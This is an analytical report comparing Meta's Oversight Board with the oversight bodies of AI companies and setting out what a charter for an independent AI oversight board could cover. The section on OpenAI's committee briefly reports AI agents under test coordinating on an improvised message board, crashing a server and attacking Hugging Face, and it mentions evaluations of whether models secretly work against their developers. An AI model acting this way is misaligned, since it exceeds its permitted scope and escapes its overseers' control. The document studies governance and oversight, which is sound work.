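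Sometimes Meta measures something other than what the board asked about. In 2021 it mistook an Indigenous artist's post about the unmarked graves of children at a Canadian residential school for hate speech and removed it. The board asked Meta to test how accurately its reviewers handle art and other posts that condemn abuses. Meta replied that it had no ready sample of such posts and that experts would have to label one by hand. Thirteen months later it instead reported on the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement as a whole, which it described as "consistently very high". A system can be accurate overall and still make mistakes on the small group of posts the board was worried about.

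### Why a board member values the advice more than the orders

Yoshino teaches constitutional law at New York University. When he interviewed for the board, he kept asking whether its rulings were binding, because he didn't want to serve as a "heat shield" for Meta. In an August 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), he said he now thinks the board's recommendations have had more effect than its binding rulings.

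His reason is that many of the binding rulings correct obvious mistakes. One example he gave was a post showing a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a caption hinting at suicide by hanging. Anyone at Meta who had looked at it properly would have seen that it broke the rules. The order to remove it dealt with only that post, but the board also asked Meta whether it trained moderators to recognise hateful messages that people disguise in this way, and a good answer would affect many posts.

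Yoshino is judging his own institution, so he has an interest in finding that it works. But his ranking is more credible than general praise would be, because in it he plays down the power that distinguishes the board from an ordinary advisory council.

Klonick, who studied the board's creation, said in the same conversation that she had not expected the recommendations to matter so much. While she was researching the board, some of Meta's 50 or so most senior people told her they opposed it, and some of them had tried to kill it. She said they have since come to value it, and that Meta's policy staff like the board because it does difficult thinking for them and brings in outside groups they would otherwise struggle to consult.

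Klonick does not work for Meta or the board and has followed both for years, but she did not name the executives. They may approve of the board because they have found that its advice improves their decisions, or because they can decline that advice and have found the board less troublesome than they had feared.

### One decision for every 8,600 appeals

The board hears a tiny share of the cases people bring, though Klonick called this common criticism "misguided". In 2024 it received 558,235 cases, eight from Meta and the rest from users, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 cases. Of those decisions, 31 were summary decisions on mistakes Meta had already admitted, and only the other 34 examined a live dispute.

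For users who want their own posts restored, this is close to having no remedy, as Evelyn Douek predicted before the board opened. Klonick replies that most of the other cases are simple errors that Meta willingly corrects, and that the board is more useful when it finds out why errors happen.

Some of the board's cases have changed what Meta does. In 2022 the board took up a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of forbidden images, so Meta's systems automatically removed it whenever anyone posted it. In its five-year review, the board warns that these banks can spread one wrong decision across thousands or even millions of posts. The board asked Meta to recheck images whose removal users often appealed successfully. In response, Meta set up a team to manage the banks and added a mechanism that detects sudden surges of wrongful matches.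 These changes probably helped many people who had never heard of the board.

The board can't tell from a single case how common a fault is. When Meta wrongly removed several American posts about abortion, the board wanted to know whether these were isolated errors or part of a pattern. It recommended that Meta regularly publish the data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rules against threats. Meta had not provided the data by the time of the five-year review, so the question remained unanswered.

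Appeals can also miss a serious problem. For years Meta ran a system called cross-check, which gave prominent users extra reviews before Meta removed their posts. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for days or longer while they awaited review. No user's appeal had led the board to this problem before a whistleblower made it public. The board's investigation was effective. It led to 32 recommendations, and Meta reported that it had cut the time taken to resolve 90% of the reviews by 96%.

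Most appeals to the board come from rich countries. In 2024, 33% came from the United States and Canada and 25% from Europe, compared with 7% from Central and South Asia and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. The board can choose cases to offset this imbalance, but only from those it receives.

### The policy changes of January 2025

In its five-year review, the board admitted to "frustrations and moments when hoped-for impact did not materialise" (quoted in Geo News, *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*). The largest setback came in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second term began, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Telegraph India's *Meta's oversight board slams hasty policy shift on misinformation, hate speech*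 reported that Meta dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on describing women as household objects. Meta also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship.

Meta did not need the board's permission to change its policies. The board responded in April 2025 with its first rulings on posts affected by the new rules. It said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had not disclosed whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. The board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess whether the changes would do more harm in countries at war or in crisis.

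The board let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but ordered it to remove other posts that contained racist slurs. Meta welcomed the decisions that favoured free expression and did not comment on the rest.

Meta and the board continued to work together after the dispute. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, said that Meta was still sending it new cases at the usual rate, and in May 2026 CNA reported that Meta had agreed to fund it through 2028. Meta also asked for advice on part of the overhaul. In November 2025, ten months after the announcement, it asked the board how to expand Community Notes beyond the United States. Meta had introduced this system in place of fact-checkers, and it lets users write and rate corrections to other people's posts.

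The board replied in March 2026. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the board advised against introducing the system, or urged great caution, in repressive states, armed conflicts and countries approaching major elections, but did not tell Meta to stop the rollout. The board also doubted that the notes could serve as Meta's main answer to misinformation, since few reach users and those that do often arrive late. In April 2025 it had recommended that Meta assess how well Community Notes worked and publish the results every six months. Meta now told the board that the company had only "limited data" from the American version.

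By September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing its fact-checkers there. The board publicly urged Meta not to replace them. So the board has had a say in where and how Meta extends Community Notes, but Meta made the basic decision to adopt the system without the board and has not reversed it.

### Deepfakes and elections in 2026

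Labels for AI-generated content are among the board's clearest successes, yet in 2026 it repeatedly found that Meta's approach to such content was failing. In March it ruled that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on a fabricated video of destroyed buildings in Haifa that a Facebook page posted during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. According to *AI deepfakes during war* in The Indian Express, the board called Meta's labelling "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" and found that the company did not consistently label even content made with its own AI tools.

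On 17 September 2026, the board ruled on two deepfakes of women. One showed a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the councillor and another person reported the video after it appeared in November 2025, and both appealed when Meta left it up. No human at Meta looked at it. When the board raised the case, Meta decided that the video broke no rule and did not need an AI label.

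A majority of the board held that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority thought it was aimed at the politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. If the video had not been hate speech, the majority would have favoured a high-risk label, while others would have preferred a milder label or removal.

The second video mocked a young Muslim woman who campaigns on health, and the board found that it broke the rules on bullying. According to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* (2026), the board described Meta's policies on AI-generated content as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". Meta said it would comply with both rulings within seven days. The board also made 12 recommendations. They include wider use of high-risk labels, harsher penalties for repeat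 offenders and lower placement of labelled content in users' feeds (TechCentral.ie, *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*).

The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* describes another case like the councillor's. Meta's own system had flagged an Instagram video from September 2025 as potentially harmful. Two users reported it and one appealed, but again no one reviewed it. Meta had adopted the labels that the board asked for in 2024, which the board rightly counts as a success, but labels help little when nobody at the company looks at the video.

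In 2023, after a case about a Brazilian general's speech, the board also recommended that Meta create a framework for judging its own work during elections and report on the results. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had an eight-part framework for use in every election it monitors. The board welcomed this but said it had not yet seen the framework in use and could not tell whether it worked.

On 20 October 2026 the board reported "recurrent enforcement failures" around the American midterm elections and Brazil's presidential election, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). Meta had removed the accounts of political activists in the United States, and technical restrictions had affected the accounts of a Brazilian presidential candidate. Meta denied favouring either side in Brazil and blamed technical errors for disabling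 some of President Lula's advertisements. It apologised for taking down the Instagram account of the American protest movement No Kings and attributed the removal to automated systems. These failures don't prove that Meta ignored the board's 2023 recommendation to develop a way to measure its performance in elections, because Meta could have developed one and still performed badly.

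## What oversight bodies do AI companies already have?

No AI company appears to have created an outside board with the power to bind it on safety. In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos were still urging AI companies to set up such boards. Meta builds AI models, but its Oversight Board has no say over how the company tests or releases them. A founding member called the board "the only attempt so far at independent platform governance" in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, published by Just Security.

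AI companies have relied on committees of directors, a trust, and reviewers they hire. Some of these have more formal power than Meta's Oversight Board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors. But outsiders learn very little about what either body does.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

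OpenAI's directors created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he was helping to review the safety practices of the company he ran (OpenAI, 2024).

That September, OpenAI turned the committee into an oversight committee of the board, as the committee itself had recommended. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The Decoder reported that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could do so alone.

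The committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI made 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. One concession requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Another concession lets the committee, now part of the Foundation's board, require the company to reduce a risk or stop a release.

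Because OpenAI made these promises to state officials, it would find them harder to drop than the commitments in a safety framework, which a company can usually rewrite by itself.

The committee is still made up of OpenAI directors. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, it had four members in November 2025, three of whom also sat on the company's board. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety.

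In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the US government centre that tests AI models. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Christiano appears to be that director. In his government job, he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

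A day after joining, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment shows that OpenAI will accept a public critic on the committee. But outsiders cannot judge the committee by his standard, because its proceedings are confidential.

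### How the committee has used its powers

When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had led to delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted.

The delays are good evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But Kolter did not identify the models or explain what had worried the committee, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the delays led to fixes for serious problems. Meta's board, by contrast, publishes its reasons for every standard decision.

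The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the committee deserves blame. The Oversight Board member writing in Just Security points out that the committee's existence did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, despite calls for caution, some of them from former employees. The committee may have approved the features, objected to them or never considered them.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a more serious question about what the committee knew. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed in May that AI agents from separate tests were communicating on an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later, and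 the attack followed within days.

The committee is overseeing OpenAI's investigation, but the company has not made clear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. A power to stop releases would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were still in testing. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have intervened earlier, but only if someone had told it what was happening.

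The committee may also lack the staff to find such problems itself. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company. Under the restructuring agreements, the company must give the Foundation the money and people it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish how much support it provides and the resolution that defines the committee's authority. Without that resolution, outsiders do not know which decisions OpenAI counts as "safety and security" decisions.

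In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from training to internal use and then to release. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. The wording doesn't specify when staff must involve the committee. OpenAI also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met the company's safety standards, but it didn't say whether the committee was involved in that decision.

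### Two frameworks at OpenAI

The mission is a broad enough standard for the committee to carry out both adequacy and compliance reviews.

To check compliance, the committee would have to decide which policy to use. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, the older document provides for outside parties to conduct evaluations and test safeguards, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also applies to models OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models released to others.

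OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework. A committee that checked only the commitments with legal consequences would therefore miss some of the company's stronger promises.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its trust a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested". They are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

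Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, while Meta appoints the trustees who manage the Oversight Board's money. Anthropic's trustees therefore depend less on the company for reappointment. Their chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic intends to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October, before the share sale. It had seven seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, and preferred shareholders had elected a third director. The trust controlled the other four seats but had temporarily given up its majority by filling only three of them, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The six directors could therefore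 split evenly, in which case Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees disagreed with a decision to release a model, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them. Electing and replacing directors gives the trustees great power over the company's long-term direction, but it is a clumsy way to correct a single missed test.

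Anthropic's safety policy gives the trustees more direct roles. Before its 2026 rewrite, the company had to consult them on policy changes and show them its reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, the trustees also received internal and external feedback on a deployment decision before Anthropic went ahead. Under the current policy, the trust must approve Anthropic's decision to continue when it judges the risk across the industry to be high.

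These arrangements mainly let the trustees see what Anthropic has written about itself. To check a report against the underlying records, they would need the right to demand documents or question staff. The trust agreement might give them that right, but loops noted in October that the agreement was not public.

### Who can overrule the trust

Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's trust "genuinely innovative" but criticize its "near-total opacity". They object to its unpublished agreement and short terms, and say that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override its decisions.

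loops did not find the override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's basic legal document. Shareholders could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities in several classes of shares. loops therefore inferred that any power to dissolve the trust against its will must be in the trust agreement.

The registration statement, filed on 26 October, showed that Anthropic was also giving its founders more power. Its seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a separate company, in which each continuing founder has one vote. They will be able to choose the directors for the board seats that the trust does not control. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

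If he is right, the trust protects better against outside investors than against Anthropic's own leaders. Investors who wanted to weaken safety rules for profit would struggle to remove the trustees without the founders' support. But if the founders wanted to weaken the rules and the trustees resisted, the founders could overrule them with help from employees.

Anthropic argues in the filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says it has planned for the possible loss of the Class T share in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. Anthropic declined to comment further to Reuters, whose account appeared in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

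There is a good case for some kind of override, because the trustees elect their own successors and nobody could otherwise remove a group that had become incompetent or reckless. But the public needs to know how large a majority it requires and whose votes count, since an override that the founders could easily use would defeat much of the trust's purpose.

Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

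Dario Amodei has presented the trust as an example of accountability while accepting that "the industry should continue to explore mechanisms that go further".

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's policy

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for external audit, the second-highest score in their study, because it promises an outside review of its compliance about once a year. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% because it promises annual external audits and seeks expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards.

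Anthropic lost marks for limiting the review to procedure, so the reviewer does not have to assess the quality of the tests behind a report. The reviewers of its Risk Reports, however, can examine the company's argument for continuing.

Anthropic commissions the compliance review and decides what access the reviewer gets. The public would learn most from the review if the reviewer could publish an unfavourable conclusion without Anthropic's permission. Stelling and colleagues checked all twelve frameworks for a related promise that outside evaluators could write their reports independently and without suppression, and gave every company a score of zero.

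### How the frameworks scored on oversight

Stelling and colleagues found that companies did slightly better on governance than on safety planning as a whole, with median scores of 20% and 18%. Anthropic had the highest governance score, at 49%, and Cohere the lowest, at 7%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance point would have scored 75%. The gap between what most companies promised and what at least one had already promised was larger for governance than for any other part of the study.

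Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap may be easier to close than the others. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used for decades, but measuring the risk of an AI model may require methods that nobody has invented yet.

| Oversight arrangement | Highest scores | Scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee responsible for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; the other nine 10% or less |
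| Oversight body outside the board of directors | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; ten companies 0% |
| Executive in charge of risk | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies 0%, including OpenAI and Meta |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50% |

OpenAI scored 90% because its framework lets the Safety and Security Committee demand reports and review decisions, and lets the board reverse those decisions. The score is based on the framework's wording and doesn't measure how often the committee uses these powers or whether it has enough staff.

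Companies can make their oversight arrangements less visible when they revise a framework. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review its safety decisions. The next version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". DeepMind may still use the same councils, but readers of the new framework cannot tell who is responsible.

### The White House Accord

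On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to four layers of oversight, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes:

1. Controls on each model during training and deployment, including controls to stop it from hacking other systems. A control, in auditing, is a specific step that someone can check.
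2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new law, though the signatories accept that governments might later make the steps compulsory. They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They plan to meet regularly to develop standards.

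The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company could pass with a weak control that works as designed. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the accord's four commitments, as reported, requires the findings to be published.

Even so, the accord calls for arrangements that most signatories had not promised before. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on internal audit. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10% on external audit. OpenAI was the only signatory to score above 25% for a board risk committee.

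OpenAI took a step on the third layer in November, when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said their work supports its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that some will study unreleased models or models still in training. Apollo, for instance, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

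This work could reveal dangers that a paperwork check would miss. The four assignments concern the behaviour of models and the quality of OpenAI's tests and monitoring, but as ITPro describes them, none is a general review of whether OpenAI has kept its published commitments. OpenAI announced the agreements shortly after California sued it. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

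Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that its board has a safety and risk committee, which corresponds to the fourth layer. The committee's two members are Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected both, so the committee gives the trust's appointees a direct role in safety. Anthropic may have planned the committee before the accord.

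### The existing bodies compared

Each of these arrangements gives a different answer to the five questions about appointment, money, standards, access and binding force.

| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's annual compliance reviewer | Auditor and board committee under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The OpenAI Foundation's board, from among its directors | The existing trustees | Anthropic | Each company |
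| Who pays it? | OpenAI's company must supply the resources the Foundation reasonably needs | The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic | Anthropic, which commissions the review | Presumably each company |
| What standard does it apply? | OpenAI's mission | Anthropic's public benefit purpose | The procedures in Anthropic's safety policy | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
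| What may it see? | Reports and information from the company; the chair can also attend its board meetings | Company reports and feedback; any wider rights would depend on the trust agreement | What Anthropic agrees to provide | Auditors' reports for the committee; each company arranges its auditor's access |
| What binds the company? | Agreements with two attorneys general, which let the committee require safeguards or stop a release | The trust's power to elect and remove most directors, unless others override it | Anthropic's own promise to commission the review | A voluntary promise |

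## What should a charter for an AI oversight board cover?

Most calls for an outside board at AI companies come from members of Meta's Oversight Board. Their proposals explain how to keep such a board independent but give less detail on who could bring it a case, when it would rule, and what it should do if the company rewrites the policy under review. A charter has to cover these points. Meta's charter is only partly useful as a model, because skipping a safety test differs in several ways from wrongly deleting a post.

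### Proposals from members of Meta's board

Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, argued that chatbots raise many of the same disputes about speech as social media, except that the company's own product now produces the words. They found the rules for chatbots thin. OpenAI's guidelines were just over 1,000 words long, and Meta's chatbot policy was about three pages, compared with roughly 80 for its social networks. They wanted users to be able to object to false or harmful answers, get a reply and, in cases of severe harm, reach a person. They also wanted companies to take independent outside advice seriously, but they did not set out terms for a board.

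In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its AI model Claude, an 80-page account of the values and judgment it wants the model to have. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objected that the document sets out how the model should behave but makes no commitments to its users. If Claude wrongly refuses to answer a political question, the user has no right to an explanation or an appeal. Nossel called for a bill of rights for users and an independent oversight mechanism. The board published the piece on its website, though she did not write it on behalf of the full board. An article in Lawfare also notes that no independent outsider settles disputes about what an AI constitution means.

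In July, Yoshino and Lemos extended the argument from chatbots' answers to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape democratic control. They listed the minimum features of a credible board:

- funding that the company cannot take back
- members with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- members from all over the world
- published decisions that give reasons
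- a defined remit that can adapt to the company's changing problems, and a duty to act
- a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

In September, Nossel returned to the subject in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), drawing on her experience at Meta to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The whole Oversight Board then addressed AI developers in an open letter of 1 October, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the board insisted that overseers be independent of the companies they oversee, come from diverse backgrounds and not work in isolation.

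Two days earlier, the signatories of the White House Accord had promised to set up independent committees to receive their auditors' findings. Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) places these committees "within or alongside" the boards of directors. If that reflects the accord's text, a company could perhaps keep the promise by using an outside board.

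These authors know from experience how a company behaves towards an oversight board, but they also have a stake in the idea, because the board wants work beyond Meta. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the board tested ten AI models on political speech, with no formal means of influencing the companies that made them. None of those companies had publicly shown interest in working with the board. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, which summarises another Engadget report, says some AI companies have privately signalled that they would be open to doing so. But Meta has so far declined to move ahead with the process that would let the board work for others.

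### Inside or outside the company

*My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, advised Anthropic to develop something like case law around Claude's constitution. A panel of AI models with different instructions could help judge whether Claude was following the constitution, and a final board of human adjudicators would work much like an independent judiciary.

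Another article in Lawfare proposes that AI companies build internal courts, whose rulings would gradually clarify vague rules for models. It describes these courts as far better suited to AI than Meta's board. An internal court would get information more easily, but managers could close it whenever they liked. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies this weakness in all internal bodies, and adds that employees who sit on them have less protection if they oppose their employer.

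Schuett and colleagues use "ethics board" for any group meant to promote ethical behaviour at a company, so their options range from staff committees to bodies like Meta's Oversight Board. An outside board can be a nonprofit or a company with its own directors, and its members can have contracts with either the board or the AI company. The main advantage of an outside board is that a contract can make its decisions legally binding. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an outside board for that same reason, and they think it would take longer to learn how the company works.

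Even under a binding contract, the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board would be liability for breach of contract. A charter should also state whether the company can ever override a decision. One option in the paper would let the company's directors do so if they reached the same voting majority as the board, but directors chosen by the same founders or investors could probably reach that majority more easily than a diverse board could.

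### Who could bring a case

A board whose charter relied on appeals from users would hear almost no cases about safety frameworks. Unlike a Facebook user whose post Meta has removed, people outside an AI company normally don't know when its staff have skipped a safety test. Appeals make more sense for documents such as Claude's constitution, because users see the model's answers.

Employees are the most likely to know about a skipped test. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers. Because the board has a contract with the company, an employee could show it sensitive material without making that material public. But Schuett and colleagues warn that a badly run arrangement could easily make things worse.

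A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows what employees might fear. The company dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

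Whoever is right, an employee following the dispute would struggle to know which conversations with outsiders were safe. A charter could provide that a report to the board never counts as a breach of confidentiality. The company would have to put the same promise in its employment contracts, because its staff are not parties to the charter.

Outside evaluators might also notice a missing test. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. Evaluators could bring serious disagreements to the board as cases. An evaluator who depends on the company for access would risk losing it by bringing a case, so the charter should forbid the company from ending access in retaliation.

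The company should be able to refer cases to the board, especially when it is unsure what one of its promises requires. But if most cases came from these referrals, the company would largely control what the board discussed.

The board also needs the power to open a case itself. Meta's board chooses only from what users and Meta send it, and it did not learn through an appeal about the cross-check system that shielded prominent users. An AI board with this power could follow up on a press report, a former employee's tip or an odd omission in a published risk report. To apply Yoshino and Lemos's "duty to act", the charter could require the board to explain publicly why it declined to investigate a serious and credible complaint, unless the explanation would expose the person who made it.

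### Before or after release

Meta can reverse a deletion months later by restoring the post, though that may be too late for the user's purpose. An AI company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo harm the model has already helped someone cause.

The board would need to do some of its work before a release. Schuett and colleagues call the release decision a decisive moment and suggest that an ethics board could review it, much as university review boards approve research on human subjects. They also warn that staff may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

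The charter could provide for a short check before each release and a longer review afterwards, since a full investigation before every release would probably be too slow and a hurried one could give false reassurance. In the short check, the board would ask whether staff had completed every test the framework required and whether the right people had approved the results. The later review would take up the harder question of whether the tests were any good. If the board found during the short check that a test was missing, it would need a remedy, possibly including the power to delay the release.

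Checking a model at release would still be too late in some cases, such as the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. If a company uses a model internally, the short check should come before staff give the model wide access to the company's systems or let it do research with little supervision.

The rules on meetings affect whether the board can act. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board that can hold emergency meetings only when the company requests them cannot respond properly to emergencies, and that a board may fail to act at all if too many members must be present or agree. An AI board should also be able to speed up any case without the company's consent, which Meta's board cannot always do.

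### Who would sit on it

A member of Meta's Oversight Board can watch a disputed video and, with advice on language and context, judge whether it threatens someone. But to decide whether a company properly tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a member would have to understand how the test worked and whether it revealed everything the model could do. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Frazier raised this objection with Yoshino, doubting that it would be easy to find people with enough expertise, background knowledge and time to judge such decisions.

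Schuett and colleagues also think most members of an ethics board would lack the specialised knowledge to review how a company manages risk, and that part-time members might not have enough time. The ethics board of Axon, a police technology company, had only two official meetings a year. Full-time members would learn more about the company, but they would be expensive, and few qualified people are free to take such a job.

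Yoshino and Lemos want members from many countries because AI affects people everywhere. Carozza and Nossel made a similar point about OpenAI's mental health council. ChatGPT was available in over 150 countries, but every member of the council except one Briton came from North America. An AI board that chose only leading technical experts would probably have the same problem, since so many of them work in a few places.

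Not every member needs both qualities. Technical staff could establish what a company had done, and a more varied group of members could decide what its promises meant and whether it had kept them. An AI board would need a much larger technical staff, relative to its size, than Meta's Oversight Board has, and a few members who could challenge that staff's conclusions.

Many of the people best qualified to serve on a board have worked for AI companies or hold shares in them. The AI Evaluator Forum says that organisations embedding evaluators should not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept rewards that depend on the evaluators' findings. A charter could apply similar limits to board members and add a waiting period for former employees of AI companies.

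The first appointments need particular care. Google closed an outside AI advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over two members. Schuett and colleagues recommend a separate committee to choose the first members. After that, the board should choose its own members, because a company that fills vacancies can gradually change the board's direction.

The board would also have to leave some details out of its public decisions. Meta's board can usually describe a disputed post in full, but a detailed ruling on a weapons test or a security failure could help an attacker. The charter could allow a confidential annex for such details, as long as the public decision still gave the board's conclusion and as much of the reasoning as possible.

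### When the company rewrites the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued in its defence that if one company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace, and that the old promise had never been as firm as readers thought. Both points have some force. But if a company will pause only when it has a comfortable lead, its promise doesn't apply in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

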